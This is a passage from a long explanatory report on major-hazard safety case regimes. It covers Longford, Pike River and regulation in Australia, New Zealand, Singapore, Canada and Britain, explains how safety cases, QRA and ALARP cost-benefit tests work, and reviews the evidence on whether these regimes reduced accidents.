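Onshore plants came under separate state laws. The 1996 national standard was based on a draft of Europe's second Seveso directive, but it had no legal force until a government put it into regulations. In Victoria, oil and gas from the Bass Strait platforms came ashore at Longford, where Esso ran three gas plants. The offshore safety case regime covered the platforms but not the plants.

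On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated hot oil through the oldest of the three plants stopped. Without the oil, parts of the plant cooled to around −48 °C, and the steel of a heat exchanger became brittle. When hot oil flowed again, the exchanger broke open. More than 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the vapour drifted some 170 metres to gas-fired heaters and ignited. Two workers died and eight were injured. AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, an entry in an Australian disaster database, estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

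Many specialists considered Esso's safety management system among the best in the world, and six months before the explosion an outside team had concluded that the company was applying it successfully. The royal commission into the accident found the system "repetitive, circular, and impenetrable", in the words of Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999). It concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge they needed. None of the people at the scene, who had more than 200 years of experience at Longford between them, recognised the danger of the cold.

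A standard way to find such dangers is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the temperature fell too low. Esso had done this for its two newer gas plants. It planned a study of the oldest one for 1995 and included the cost in its budgets until 1998, but never carried it out. The commission thought it inconceivable that the study would have missed the hazard.

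The commission also criticised the Victorian government for not making Esso produce a safety report in line with the national standard. A safety case might not have saved the two men. Esso had assessed the plant's risks in 1994, but it concentrated on equipment failure and operator error and left out the loss of oil flow. It could have put that same assessment into a safety case, along with an impressive account of its management system. The safety case would have helped only if the regulator had the expertise to ask why the oldest plant was the one without a HAZOP.

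### Victoria's licences

Victoria introduced its regulations in June 2000. They followed the national standard but left out land-use planning and the environment, which were beyond the workplace regulator's powers. They also added requirements for operators to involve workers in preparing the safety case and to monitor how well the controls on major hazards performed.

Victoria also required a licence, a stricter control than Britain uses for its chemical sites. A licence lasts up to five years, and the regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, can refuse it if the safety case is inadequate. Cooke and Sheers (2003), in *Safety Case Implementation*, write that after Longford the public and the government were determined to refuse a licence to any facility that could not demonstrate that it controlled its major hazards.

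Both authors worked for WorkSafe, so their account is not neutral, but they are frank about the difficulties. Operators of about 50 sites, ranging from multinationals' oil refineries to privately owned chemical warehouses, had two years to write their safety cases. WorkSafe had one safety case officer for every eight sites, and still had to compete with industry and other states for the few people with the right skills. Many companies with good safety records were surprised to find gaps in their compliance. The warehouses progressed most slowly because they had fewer formal systems and competed too fiercely to work together.

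WorkSafe frustrated companies by declining to approve safety cases in stages or act as their consultant. It did agree to examine a sample of each case before the final submission, following one hazard through to its controls. By the deadline in June 2002, 42 sites had submitted safety cases. About a tenth of the original 50 had cut their stocks of dangerous substances far enough to leave the regime. One of these, a salvage company, decided that recovering arsenic was not worth the cost of a safety case, so the regulations removed that hazard before anyone had assessed a safety case for it.

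WorkSafe had six months to assess each case, and soon realised that an operator might lose its licence over faults it could easily correct. The government amended the regulations to allow up to 12 months where necessary. According to *Post Licensing Oversight and Inspection of Major Hazard Facilities* (Cooke, Sinclair and Sheers, 2004), the existing sites had their licences by the end of June 2003.

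Victoria now has around 40 major hazard facilities, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *What is a major hazard facility*. To renew a licence, the operator must revise and resubmit its safety case. WorkSafe can also attach conditions to the licence. For example, the register in WorkSafe's *Major hazard facilities* includes a Cooper Energy site whose staff work for a related company. Cooper must tell the regulator immediately if that arrangement changes, because the legal duties fall on the employer.

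### The model laws

The rest of Australia moved more slowly. The Australian Government (2007) wrote the national standard into the regulations for workplaces under federal law. In 2011 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a model work health and safety law, with regulations that require a safety case and a licence for major hazard facilities. Every state and territory except Victoria, which kept its own legislation, has since adopted the model Act. Western Australia was the last to do so, in 2022.

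The model Act also defines "reasonably practicable", which Britain had left to the courts. The duty holder must first consider the likelihood and severity of harm and the available precautions, and only then the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliaments that enacted it thus wrote the test from the Edwards case into statute.

Under the model regulations, an operator must have much of its system working before it applies for a licence. SafeWork SA, the South Australian regulator, requires operators to consult the emergency services on an emergency plan and to test it before applying. Similarly worded regulations have not produced uniform practice, and a company with sites in both New South Wales and Victoria had to make rather different arguments in each state. In its *Public comment response form*, a submission to a review of the model regulations, the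 chemical company Qenos complained that regulators in New South Wales were interested in numerical estimates of risk, while those in Victoria put more weight on which extra controls the company had considered and why it had rejected them.

### New Zealand

In 1992 New Zealand replaced much of its detailed safety law with an Act in the Robens tradition, which imposed a general duty. It also reduced its specialist mines inspectorate. On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on the South Island and killed 29 men. In the 48 days before, workers had reported methane at explosive levels 21 times. The mine's only second exit was a ladder up the ventilation shaft, which the royal commission considered inadequate. Britain had required mines to have a second exit since shortly after the Hartley disaster.

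The royal commission blamed the company for putting coal production ahead of safety, and the labour department for failing to stop it. New Zealand had relaxed its rules but had only two mines inspectors in the whole country, too few to challenge what operators did instead.

New Zealand created a specialist agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, in 2013 and passed the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which largely follows the Australian model law. Coal mines were given detailed rules on managing their main hazards, such as gas and roof falls, rather than a requirement to produce safety cases. These rules are similar to those in Queensland and New South Wales. The *Health and Safety at Work (Major Hazard Facilities) Regulations 2016* require sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to have a safety case accepted by WorkSafe, and those with smaller quantities to have a safety management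 system. Separate regulations require safety cases for offshore petroleum.

In 2025 the New Zealand government announced plans to narrow the 2015 Act. Small, low-risk businesses would mainly have to manage critical risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure people, and WorkSafe would give more guidance and do less enforcement. The narrower duties would have little effect on major hazard sites, whose risks are critical by definition. The shift away from enforcement could matter more, since a safety case regime depends on a regulator that is willing to reject inadequate safety cases.

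### Singapore and Canada

Singapore began requiring safety cases for major hazard installations in 2017, although no disaster there had prompted the change. Its refineries and chemical plants are close together, many of them on one island, so a fire at one plant can threaten its neighbours. Singapore brought officials from its workplace, environmental and civil defence agencies together in one Major Hazards Department, which avoided much of the divided jurisdiction that had caused problems in Australia.

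Canada has a similar legal inheritance and similar general duties on employers, but it regulates its Atlantic oil fields differently. In 1982 the drilling rig Ocean Ranger sank off Newfoundland, and all 84 people on board died. Operators there must now submit a safety plan to get authorisation for their work. Under regulations made in 2009, the plan had to summarise the hazard studies, the results of the risk evaluation and the measures to control the risks. An independent body also had to certify that the installation was fit for use.

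A safety plan therefore contains much of the same information as a safety case. The main difference is that the 2009 regulations required the operator to describe its studies and measures, whereas a British or Australian operator has to argue that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Canada also relied more on certificates, as Britain did before Piper Alpha, and kept safety and the management of oil resources under the same joint federal and provincial boards. After a helicopter carrying offshore workers crashed in 2009 and killed 17 people, a public inquiry recommended a separate safety regulator, but the governments did not create one.

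| Country and sector | Trigger | Instrument | Regulator | Permission required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, offshore | Piper Alpha, 1988 | Safety case | State and territory authorities, then NOPSA (2005) and NOPSEMA (2012) | Acceptance |
| Australia, onshore in Victoria | Longford, 1998 | Safety case | WorkSafe Victoria | Licence |
| Australia, onshore under the model law | 1996 standard and national harmonisation | Safety case | State, territory and federal regulators | Licence |
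| New Zealand, largest major hazard sites | Pike River, 2010 | Safety case | WorkSafe New Zealand | Acceptance |
| Singapore, onshore | No single accident | Safety case | Major Hazards Department | Registration, with assessment of the case |
| Canada, Atlantic offshore | Ocean Ranger, 1982 | Safety plan and certificate of fitness | Two joint federal and provincial boards | Authorisation |

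## What happens to a safety case from first draft to inspection?

Under any of these laws, the operator starts by working out what could go wrong. Suppose a company runs a gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. A riser, the vertical section of a gas pipeline that runs from the seabed up to the deck, is close to the living quarters. The company has to convince HSE that it has controlled the risk from the riser and every other major hazard on board.

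### Finding the hazards and drawing the bowtie

The company's engineers look for hazards with methods such as the HAZOP study, which Esso never carried out on its oldest plant at Longford. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, warns that missing a hazard at this stage can undermine every later decision.

The engineers also have to work out how an accident would spread. In *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, a 1992 comparison with onshore chemical sites, Mansfield likens a platform to an island, often smaller than a football field, that holds a hotel, a heliport, a refinery and a power station. A chemical works can keep dangerous equipment well away from offices and houses, but a platform has no room for that. Cullen therefore wanted supporting studies of fire, of damage to the emergency systems, of smoke and gas entering the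 accommodation, and of evacuation, escape and rescue.

A company can summarise what it finds in a bowtie diagram. The knot in the middle represents the moment when the company loses control of the hazard, in this case when gas escapes from the riser. The possible causes are on the left, such as corrosion, a supply boat hitting the riser, or a crane dropping a load on it. A line runs from each cause to the knot and shows the barriers that should stop the cause from leading to a leak. Regular measurements of the pipe wall are a barrier against corrosion, and limits on where the crane may lift are a barrier against dropped loads.

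To the right of the knot are the consequences, such as a fire that reaches the living quarters, or smoke in the refuge where the crew gathers. The lines leading to them have barriers too. Gas detectors raise the alarm, shutdown valves cut off the supply, fire walls protect the refuge, and lifeboats get people away.

The diagram can make the barriers look more independent than they are. One explosion may destroy the detectors, the power supply and the route to the fire pumps together, as happened with several systems on Piper Alpha. Cullen's study of damage to emergency systems addresses this because the operator must check which systems would still work in each kind of accident, and for how long.

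Oil & Gas UK ranks barriers by putting designing the hazard out first, then preventing the accident, detecting and limiting it, protecting people from its effects, and finally escape. Wilkinson describes an operator that decided, in anticipation of the safety case regulations, to put its accommodation on a new structure joined to the rest of the complex by a 70-metre bridge. The operator based the bridge's length on the predicted consequences of a riser failure.

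### Setting performance standards

A barrier on a diagram may not work in practice, so the company has to say how well each important one must perform. It does this by setting performance standards, which are levels of function that safety-critical items, people or procedures must meet and can be checked against. For the valve at the top of the riser, the standard might state how many seconds it may take to close, how much gas may leak through it once closed, and how often it may fail a test. Wilkinson says that without such standards neither the operator nor the regulator can measure whether a system is performing. He adds that the company should concentrate on the items that reduce the risk most.

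Early safety cases often lacked meaningful performance standards, especially for fire and gas detection and for fireproofing. In its 1995 evaluation, HSE listed this as a problem on every type of installation.

### Estimating the risk and applying the ALARP test

In a QRA, analysts multiply the expected frequency of each type of accident by the number of people it would kill, and add up the results. The total is the potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year on the installation. Analysts also estimate individual risk, the chance that a particular worker will die in an accident in a given year.

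The usual upper limits on individual risk, 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limit for workers is higher because they are assumed to accept more risk in return for the direct benefits of the job. A company cannot use cost to justify a risk above the limit. Most decisions concern risks below it, and for these the company must show that it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In Oil & Gas UK's examples, typical platforms have individual risks of 2 or 3 in 10,000, and a single valve or wall rarely changes the total much.

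Where a company uses cost-benefit analysis for this, it may refuse a safety measure only if:

cost > disproportion factor × value of preventing a death × reduction in PLL × years of effect

The disproportion factor is how many times greater than the benefit the cost can be before the disproportion becomes gross. Suppose, for example, that the company expects a riser fire once in 2,000 years and thinks it would kill 40 people. The fire then contributes 0.02 deaths a year to the PLL. A measure that removed this risk for 20 years would prevent 0.4 expected deaths. At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £0.8 million, and a disproportion factor of 6 sets the cost limit at £4.8 million. The company must adopt the measure if it costs £3 million, but may refuse it if it costs £8 million.

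HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, updated in July 2024, still values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and twice that for a death from cancer. The £2 million in the example is rounded and allows for some inflation since 2003. With the unadjusted figure, the limit falls to about £3.2 million, and the company would only just have to adopt the £3 million measure.

The choice of disproportion factor matters even more. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely. HSE also records that its nuclear inspectors used factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. They took these rules of thumb from evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's major hazards inspectors used similar numbers. With a factor of 3, the limit in the example is £2.4 million, and the company could refuse even the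 cheaper version. With a factor of 10, the limit is exactly £8 million. The company has to justify the factor it chooses.

The company also has to count the costs fairly. If installing the measure stops production for a month, it may not claim the whole month's revenue as a loss, because it can still extract and sell the gas later. It must subtract any savings, such as lower running costs, and show that it could not do the work more cheaply during a planned shutdown. It may discount future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year and must discount future costs by at least 3.5%. In the example, discounting the benefits at 1.5% lowers the limit from £4.8 million to about £4.1 million, which does not change either decision.

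According to the checklist, some of the numbers in such a calculation could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the cost is less than three times the limit, HSE doesn't regard the result as a compelling reason to refuse the measure, unless the company has used the most cautious values. An £8 million cost is only 1.7 times the £4.8 million limit, so a company that had used its best guesses would still need to give further justification for refusing.

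### The limits of quantitative risk assessment

The checklist's own worked example shows how much the spending limit depends on the estimated frequency. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts expect it once in 100,000 years. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, the benefit of eliminating it is £9,283. Even if that benefit is multiplied by 10, the company need spend only about £93,000. The limit should be about £930,000 if the analysts had underestimated the frequency by a factor of ten, an error that 25 years of watching the plant would not reveal.

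Analysts often take the failure rates for these calculations from other equipment. Wilkinson points out that failure data for ordinary valves is plentiful but may not apply to the huge, individually made shutdown valves on platforms. Mansfield expected onshore data to overstate some offshore risks, and thought the uncertainties could hide which leaks mattered most. He also noted that earlier research had concentrated on how explosions affect people at a distance, whereas on a platform everyone is close by. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, drew on about 250 cases that HSE had assessed, and focused on the explosion calculations that made cases hardest to assess and accept.

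Wilkinson's main example involves a riser much like the one above. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor beside the accommodation block, and the operator used QRA to argue that the risk did not warrant any changes. Experienced engineers disagreed. Moving the riser or building a separate accommodation platform would not have been reasonably practicable, but cheaper measures were available. The operator strengthened the blast walls and pipeline supports, and fitted a system that automatically releases the gas pressure in an emergency. The operator had relied on the calculation to stop looking for improvements before considering the obvious ones.

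QRA can also support adding a precaution. Oil & Gas UK describes a company that planned to connect a new well to an existing platform through an 8-kilometre pipeline. The company had to decide whether to fit a seabed isolation valve, which would cut off the gas in the pipeline if the riser broke. Established practice did not settle the question, because only some similar North Sea pipelines had such valves. The company calculated that flames from a broken riser could reach the underside of the refuge and the nearby lifeboats. It then combined a QRA with a cost-benefit analysis, found that the valve was reasonably practicable, and decided to fit it. The analysts were comparing two versions of the same platform and had historical figures for how often risers fail.

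In another of Oil & Gas UK's cases, the numbers were much less certain. A gas platform about 20 years old had twelve caissons, large vertical pipes that hang from the platform into the sea. One was directly above the gas export pipeline and could rupture it if it fell. The operator knew that the caissons were corroding, and two had already failed, but it had no inspection data for the parts that worried it most. It also could not test whether the pipeline's isolation valve on the seabed would close. The platform's QRA had left out the hazard of a caisson falling on the pipeline.

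The operator calculated a low and a high value for each step. The chance of the caisson failing was between 0.8% and 5.6% a year. The chance that it would hit the pipeline was between 17% and 100%, and if the isolation valve failed, the chance that the gas would ignite was between 10% and 100%. Multiplying the low values together gives a fire about once in 7,000 years, and multiplying the high values gives one about once in 18 years. Despite this range, the operator found that the risk to individuals was very probably intolerable, and shut the platform down. Before restarting, it planned to inspect the caisson, fit a restraint to hold it if it broke, and find out whether the valve worked.

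A generic failure rate would have been misleading for that caisson, because its actual condition mattered. Oil & Gas UK says companies should use information about their own equipment on ageing installations, or admit the uncertainty and act more cautiously. If the uncertainty is great enough, the company may have to take a precaution even though its cost looks grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

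Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's 1995 evaluation. Most thought that QRA had made their decisions more systematic, and many found it useful for ranking risks, but some distrusted the overall PLL figures. Companies often hired contractors for the QRA even when they wrote the rest of the safety case themselves, and some managers thought QRA's technical nature made it harder to involve the workforce.

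### From cost-benefit analysis to good practice

Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, writes that HSE championed cost-benefit analysis when offshore safety cases began, but has since retreated from it and increasingly relies on good industry practice. Hopkins, an Australian academic who studies industrial disasters, welcomes this because he thinks the methodological and moral objections to pricing lives are insurmountable. Economists' estimates of the value of a life rise with a country's income, so a multinational that followed them could justify spending far less on safety for a gas pipeline through a Nigerian town than for one through a Japanese town.

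The objection is strong against using different values for different people, but weaker against HSE's method, which uses a single value for everyone in Britain and then weights the comparison in favour of safety. A regulator that refused to put any value on preventing a death would still have to decide whether an £8 million wall was worth building, and its reasons would be harder to check.

HSE bases most of its judgements about whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable on good practice. According to its *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors add more formal techniques, including cost-benefit analysis, for high hazards and for complex or new situations. A company cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective, and a calculation alone never proves that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Companies still make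 these calculations, and in 2020 UKOPA, the association of Britain's pipeline operators, issued its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*.

Oil & Gas UK holds that good practice includes repairing a safety system the company originally fitted, and that the company may remove the system only if the original reason for it has gone. This rules out what the industry calls "reverse ALARP". For example, the owner of a platform with three years left to run could not refuse to repair a broken fire protection system on the grounds that the repair would cost far more than the small benefit over so short a time. One operator was able to retire part of a water spray system because its wells were by then producing mostly water and it had removed some of the equipment that could burn.

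The weakness of relying on good practice is that the industry helps decide what counts as good practice. HSE's definition refers to standards that HSE has recognised. Oil & Gas UK prefers a broader definition, the measures that competent organisations use against well-understood hazards, partly because it lets the industry reach a consensus "without reference to the regulator". If every company neglects the same precaution, its absence might come to look normal. The courts provide some protection. According to a 1982 judgment cited by Hopkins, a company can follow industry practice and still break the law if a safer method was reasonably practicable.

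### How HSE assesses the case

The company then submits its case through an online portal run by the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, the name under which HSE and the government's environmental regulator for offshore oil and gas work together. Staff carry out an initial review, and HSE instructs them to return any case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists in subjects such as diving and electrical control then examine the parts that concern them and raise "assessment issues" for the company to answer. When one specialist thinks a case is unacceptable but all the others would accept it, HSE calls this a "finely balanced decision" and has the people involved write down their views and meet to settle it.

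HSE began the first round of assessments in the 1990s with 61 priority cases, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994). These included at least one from each operator, so that the companies could use HSE's comments to improve their other cases. Assessors usually discussed a concern informally with the company and then sent an "issue note". A level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the company resolved the issue. A level 2 note meant that the issue might prevent acceptance. Levels 3 and 4 covered requests for information and reports on progress.

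By the end of March 1995, HSE had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and the companies had resolved all but 43 of them. Among the notes for a limited number of cases that HSE examined more closely, about 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and only 15% management systems, although Cullen had wanted the regulator to pay more attention to management.

About 10% of the notes in the sample led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management. The rest changed only the document, with 45% leading the company to clarify its argument and 45% leading it to supply more information. A single good question can still lead to a valuable improvement, though the overall result may be disappointing for so much specialist work. Across the industry, the changes that followed from assessment cost between about £10,000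 and £8 million each. One floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and a drilling rig added heat protection along the routes to its lifeboats. HSE found fundamental flaws in another rig's QRA, and the owner had to redo much of it.

HSE rarely needed its formal powers. By March 1995 it had taken enforcement action against only one installation as a result of assessing a safety case. It served an improvement notice, which is an order to put something right. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE could therefore remove a dangerous installation from British waters without recording a refusal.

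HSE argued that its indirect influence was probably at least as great as its direct influence, because companies knew that experts would read their cases and made improvements before submitting them. It admitted that this was hard to measure. Wilkinson's accommodation platform with the long bridge supports the argument, and so does an older platform. While preparing its case, the older platform's operator discovered that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and the modifications cost about £6 million. But the companies were also reacting to Piper Alpha, and some might have made such changes anyway.

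HSE was also under time pressure. By the end of March 1995, it had accepted 89 cases for existing installations. If Baily's total of 225 by the November deadline is right, it accepted about 136 more in the last eight months. Assessors had presumably already done some of the work on those cases and become quicker with practice, but they had a strong incentive to finish.

### What acceptance means

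*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of HSE instructions to inspectors, states that an accepted safety case does not mean that the installation is safe. It tells inspectors to read "demonstrate" in the regulations as "show" rather than "prove", and to rely on professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. They should treat the company's demonstration as deficient if the management system is unlikely to keep the company within the law, if the audits are unlikely to work, if the hazard analysis is too poor to support decisions, or if further risk reduction is reasonably practicable. Even if there is evidence of a significant breach of safety law, HSE can accept the case if it includes a plan to correct each failure.

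The 2005 regulations also let a company appeal to a government minister against HSE's decision, according to *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

According to the instructions, acceptance is a judgement on the information in the case and involves no verification. But Wilkinson recalls inspectors making some checks on board before acceptance, especially on new installations. On either account, much of the checking comes after acceptance. A company that deliberately misleads HSE in its case commits a serious breach, because HSE would have accepted the case on a false basis.

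### Verification and inspection

The operator must also set up a scheme for independent and competent people to examine its safety-critical items throughout the life of the installation. For a new fixed platform, the scheme has to begin before the design is complete. The verifiers check, for example, that the riser's shutdown valve is suitable and in good condition. They may work for a specialist contractor, but the legal duty to run an effective scheme stays with the operator. Nobody may verify their own repair. HSE tells its inspectors to take enforcement action if they find serious faults in the scheme, such as missing records, verifiers who lack independence, or important equipment left off the operator's list.

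Verifiers concentrate on equipment, while HSE's inspectors look at the whole operation. HSE uses what it learned during assessment to write an inspection plan for each installation. In 1995, common topics in these plans included whether the operator was making its promised improvements, whether its internal audits worked, and whether it had trained the offshore manager to handle an emergency. An operator could have described these measures convincingly in its safety case without carrying them out well.

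Hopkins suggests that an inspector should take the bowtie diagrams to the installation and check whether each barrier is in place and working. For the riser, the inspector might ask for the latest wall measurements, watch a test of the shutdown valve, and ask a crane driver where he may not lift. This takes more skill than looking for a missing guard rail. Hopkins thinks inspectors need to understand how accidents develop and talk to company risk managers as equals, so governments have to pay them much more than they traditionally have.

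### Revision and enforcement

When a platform changes, its safety case has to change too. A company that wants to connect another pipeline, for example, must first send HSE a revised case. The 2005 regulations required it to do this three months before starting the work. The company could start before HSE had accepted the revision, but could not operate the modified platform until HSE had. If it had already installed the new equipment, it could lose a lot of money if HSE rejected the revision. HSE had a similar problem with new platforms in the early 1990s, when it complained that some companies had submitted their design safety cases too late for its comments to have much effect.

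Between revisions, the operator must follow the case that HSE has accepted. HSE tells inspectors to enforce this duty on significant matters and to leave aside oversights and details that pose no serious risk. If a company operates without an accepted case, HSE instructs inspectors to treat an improvement notice as the starting point and to consider prosecution.

A general promise, such as "The company will maintain its valves", is much harder for an inspector to enforce than a specific commitment to test the riser valve every six months and repair it if it fails. Wilkinson recalls that HSE therefore pressed companies for a great deal of detail at first. The documents then grew so large that they became less useful to the companies' own staff, and operators began to write summaries to help people navigate them.

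## Did safety cases make hazardous workplaces safer?

HSE planned to evaluate its offshore regime in about 1997, two years after the deadline for having safety cases accepted. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, didn't want to wait that long, so HSE published an interim evaluation in 1995, while it was still assessing the first cases. Researchers at Aberdeen University carried out three of the five studies in it, and HSE's offshore division did the other two.

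### What companies changed and what they spent

Early in 1995 the Aberdeen researchers interviewed 78 managers at 21 duty holders and four contractors. Nine of the 21 duty holders said the regulations had directly led them to create or change their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen Report. The distinction is small, because the regulations put Cullen's recommendations into law and companies had known since 1990 roughly what was coming. Some large companies were already reorganising their management worldwide for reasons that had little to do with either, and one manager called the regulations a "happy coincidence".

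Managers generally expected the new systems to reduce accidents, but only in the long run and in combination with other things. They also thought changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than changes to equipment. Yet of the £971 million that nineteen companies reported as their safety case costs for 1992 to 1995, about 80% paid for physical work, 14% for writing the cases, and 6% for management systems, training and other internal costs. The largest named items were temporary refuges, at £202 million, and moving or separating living quarters, at £121 million. Spending doesn't measure how much a change mattered, since a cheap change in procedure can matter a great deal, and most companies left senior managers' time out of their figures.

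The researchers estimated the cost to the whole industry at about £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. That excludes the emergency shutdown valves required by the 1989 rule, on which the surveyed companies had spent another £465 million by 1992. The companies could quantify less than £20 million of benefits.

HSE had expected the benefits to arrive slowly. Its cost-benefit analysis, as revised in 1994, put the costs up to 2006 at £1.55 to £2.4 billion and the benefits at £2.6 to £4.6 billion. HSE expected only £1.1 billion of the benefits to come from preventing catastrophes, and the rest to come from better management reducing ordinary accidents. By these figures, the reduced risk of another Piper Alpha would not alone have covered the cost of the regulations.

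### The predicted fall in deaths

In the evaluation, 13 installations had safety cases that gave risk figures both before and after the planned improvements. HSE estimated that the improvements would cut expected deaths across these installations from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three single-structure platforms from the first generation of North Sea development accounted for 82% of the reduction.

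HSE did not print its formula, but its totals can be approximately reproduced by multiplying the individual risk on each installation by twice the number of people on board:

| Installation | People on board | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform, 1970 | 183 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 0.62 in 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
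| Steel platform, 1978 | 155 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 0.83 in 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 214 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 0.52 in 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Ten others | 575 | Various | Various | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1,127 | | | 3.96 | 1.12 |

HSE counted two workers for each person on board because offshore workers take turns, with one at home on leave while the other works. But it also defined individual risk as the chance of dying in a year of continuous exposure. On that definition the doubling is a mistake, because the people at home are not exposed, and the totals should be about 1.98 and 0.56. If the operators instead calculated the risk to a worker who spends half the year ashore, the doubling is correct. The percentage fall is the same either way.

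A more serious weakness is that both sets of figures were predictions, not counts of actual deaths. The operators and their contractors made these predictions in documents meant to persuade HSE to accept their installations. The "after" figures also assume that the companies would finish the work and that it would perform as designed. HSE argued that many errors cancel out when the same analysts compare the same platform before and after. That is reasonable for a faulty leak frequency that appears in both calculations, but not for excessive optimism about a new fire wall, which affects only the "after" figure.

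HSE also noted that the three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons, and that some of the reduction came from reorganising production. It had chosen the 13 because their safety cases contained usable numbers, and had not tested whether they were representative of the industry. The newest platform was designed after Piper Alpha and started production in 1993, but its operator still predicted a fall from 1.1 to 0.44 in 1,000.

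### Improvements made while writing the case

The engineering changes prompted by safety cases are easier to trace than the deaths they may have prevented. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, which was sometimes the first time an operator had systematically analysed its own installation. His examples include modified pressure relief pipework and an accommodation platform with a long bridge. He also reports early signs that, while preparing their COMAH reports, some chemical companies had found they could keep smaller stocks of dangerous substances, before HSE had examined the reports. Some companies in Victoria, Australia, reduced their stocks to escape the licensing regime altogether.

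These examples show that the process could lead to real improvements, but a former regulator chose them, and they don't show how often it did. HSE's follow-up, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), by the Aberdeen consultancy AUPEC, might have been more conclusive. According to Wilkinson, it gave more detail on successes and failures and kept the positive overall conclusion.

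Wilkinson presents the Aberdeen research as independent evidence, but the 1995 sentence he quotes, about a positive impact on safety, is from HSE's own conclusions. The Aberdeen researchers had reported the narrower finding that the industry believed the regulations had improved its approach to managing safety.

Later official reviews also relied heavily on opinion. HSE combined its research on the 2005 and 2015 regulations and deliberately kept the review "light touch". It drew on its own management data and on surveys and workshops with companies, safety representatives and inspectors. Most respondents told HSE that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. They know the installations well, but the companies and inspectors may have been inclined to favour the regime, because the companies had already paid for it and the inspectors ran it.

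### Chemical sites under COMAH

A year after COMAH came into force in 1999, HSE acknowledged that the regulations seemed to have had no significant effect on the number of serious accidents, according to Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed*. A year is too short to expect a significant effect. HSE then commissioned two studies.

The more informative of them, HSE's *Safety report regime*, concentrated on sites that were new to the regime. Researchers sent questionnaires to 303 sites, received replies from half, and carried out 43 interviews. Ninety per cent of the sites had changed their arrangements for major hazards because of COMAH, and 55% said that without it the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Few other studies asked companies so directly what they would have done without the law. But companies that took the law seriously may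 have been more likely to reply, and changing arrangements does not necessarily reduce risk. The researchers also found that writing a safety report could delay improvements, and they thought the value for money "finely balanced".

The second study is HSE's *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999*, published in 2006 as Research Report 343. It aimed to estimate the regulations' costs and benefits and compare them with the government's original forecast. Hopkins calls it probably the most serious attempt to produce such data, and quotes its main finding that there was no direct evidence that COMAH was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they would not expect statistically robust evidence for events so rare.

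This gives little support to either critics or supporters, because failing to find a benefit means little if the study could not have detected one. The comparison was also weak because CIMAH had already required safety reports, so the change in 1999 was partly from one version of the safety-case idea to another.

### Oil and gas leaks

Researchers can count offshore hydrocarbon releases, which are more common than disasters. These are accidental escapes of oil or gas, like the one that started the fire on Piper Alpha. HSE grades them as minor, significant or major. A major release could quickly affect people well beyond the immediate area, for example by reaching the refuge or the escape routes.

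Releases are a reasonable proxy for the risk of a large fire, but they cover only part of it, since a platform with few leaks can still have a poor refuge. HSE's published series also starts in 1992, the year of the safety case regulations, so it can't be used to compare releases before and after them.

In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, the economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed this record. Between 1992 and 2012 operators reported 4,294 releases, of which 192 were major and 2,003 significant. Major releases fell from an average of 19 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than four by 2011/12. Minor releases fluctuated much more.

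To allow for changes in the industry, they grouped installations by type, age, location and water depth, and modelled the yearly number of releases in each group from 1995 to 2011. In their basic model, releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They interpret this as a sign that companies and the regulator were reducing major hazards in line with the safety case regime.

The result is fragile. Adding the oil price to the model shrank the estimated fall to 0.8% a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second model, better suited to such uneven counts, gave a larger fall with the oil price included, but that estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no change. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so their effect was hard to separate from that of the passage of time.

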